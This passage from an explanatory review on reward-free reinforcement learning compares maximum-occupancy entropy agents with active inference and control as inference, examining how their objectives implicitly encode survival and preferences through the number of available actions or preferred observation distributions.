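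- A cart balancing a pole swung it from side to side, whereas a cart rewarded for not dropping the pole kept it nearly upright.
- A four-legged robot, trained by soft actor-critic with no reward, learned to stay up and wander about.

In these comparisons, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the rewarded agents act randomly often enough that both kinds of agent lived equally long on average. Longer life or added noise alone therefore doesn't explain the extra variety. The simulations show that an agent can behave in varied and competent ways without a reward for any task.

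They don't show that the agent lacks a built-in preference for survival. A dead agent has only one action, "stay", so its entropy is always zero. A living agent with nine actions can collect up to ln 9 per step, or a discounted total of about 220 with γ = 0.99. If the programmer had given the dead agent nine actions that did nothing, death would also be worth 220, and the agent would have no reason to avoid it. The same incentive led a simulated walker to do the splits instead of walking, but here the designers want it.

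Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues confirm that the agent's behavior depends heavily on the number of available actions. When they replace entropy with the KL divergence from a uniform policy, which cancels the advantage of having more actions, the best policy is a random walk that does nothing to avoid death. If the range of motor commands were narrow enough, entropy would always be negative, and the four-legged robot's best policy would be to fall over immediately.

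In another simulation, the agent controls a fence that confines a randomly moving pet. The agent keeps the fence open about half the time when β = 0 and almost always when β = 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. But a positive β rewards any unpredictable change in the state, so the agent would open the fence just as readily for a pet that wanted to stay inside. In the four-room grid, a positive β could also draw the agent to a room where its actions had random effects.

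Animals keep varying their behaviour long after learning. Mice still make occasional random choices in simple tasks after extended training, and adult male birds vary their songs more when alone than when courting. These observations count against the idea that animals always settle on one best action. However, the birdsong result could also be explained by birds practising when alone and singing their best version when courting.

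### Goals as preferred observations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, also does without a separate reward. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) point out that in both approaches, inferring states and actions doesn't produce useful behaviour until someone adds a goal. Control as inference adds the goal through the optimality variable and leaves the model of the world accurate. Active inference builds the goal into the model, as a prior that assigns preferred observations a higher probability than they really have.

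The objective in active inference includes the information an agent expects to gain about hidden states, so the agent seeks out useful observations. Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference, by contrast, supports only random exploration. Both objectives include the entropy of actions when the agent infers a policy with a uniform action prior, and neither does when it infers a fixed sequence of actions. Active inference therefore provides no separate argument for valuing random actions.

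*Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that active inference needs no explicit reward function. The designer still has to choose the preferred observations, and a distribution is an ambiguous way to state a preference. A preferred distribution of 80% warm and 20% cold could mean that the agent likes warmth more, or that it wants to be cold a fifth of the time.

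When the agent can see the state directly, the objective is the KL divergence between what the agent expects and what it prefers. Certain warmth has a divergence of 0.22, while a machine that gives warmth 80% of the time has a divergence of zero. The agent prefers the machine to both certain warmth and certain cold, which again violates independence. The machine's randomness affects this objective, but it didn't affect the entropy bonus. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) questions whether a desired distribution is a good way to express preferences, and observes that control as inference doesn't need one.

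Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared an active-inference agent with a maximum-occupancy agent in a five-by-five grid with unreliable food in two opposite corners. They adjusted the active-inference agent until its actions were about as random as the maximum-occupancy agent's and it lived about as long. The maximum-occupancy agent still travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active-inference agent, which stayed closer to the food. Their actions were similarly random, but they behaved quite differently because they valued different futures.

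Mylonas and Moreno-Bote specified what made each agent avoid starvation. They gave the active inference agent a low preference for zero energy and an equal preference for all other states. They left the maximum occupancy agent with only one action if it starved. Kiefer's *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (2025) treats both approaches as maximising entropy under constraints. According to Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, Kiefer sees the main difference as whether the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit or implicit. An explicit preference is easier to inspect and dispute than one implied by the number of available actions.
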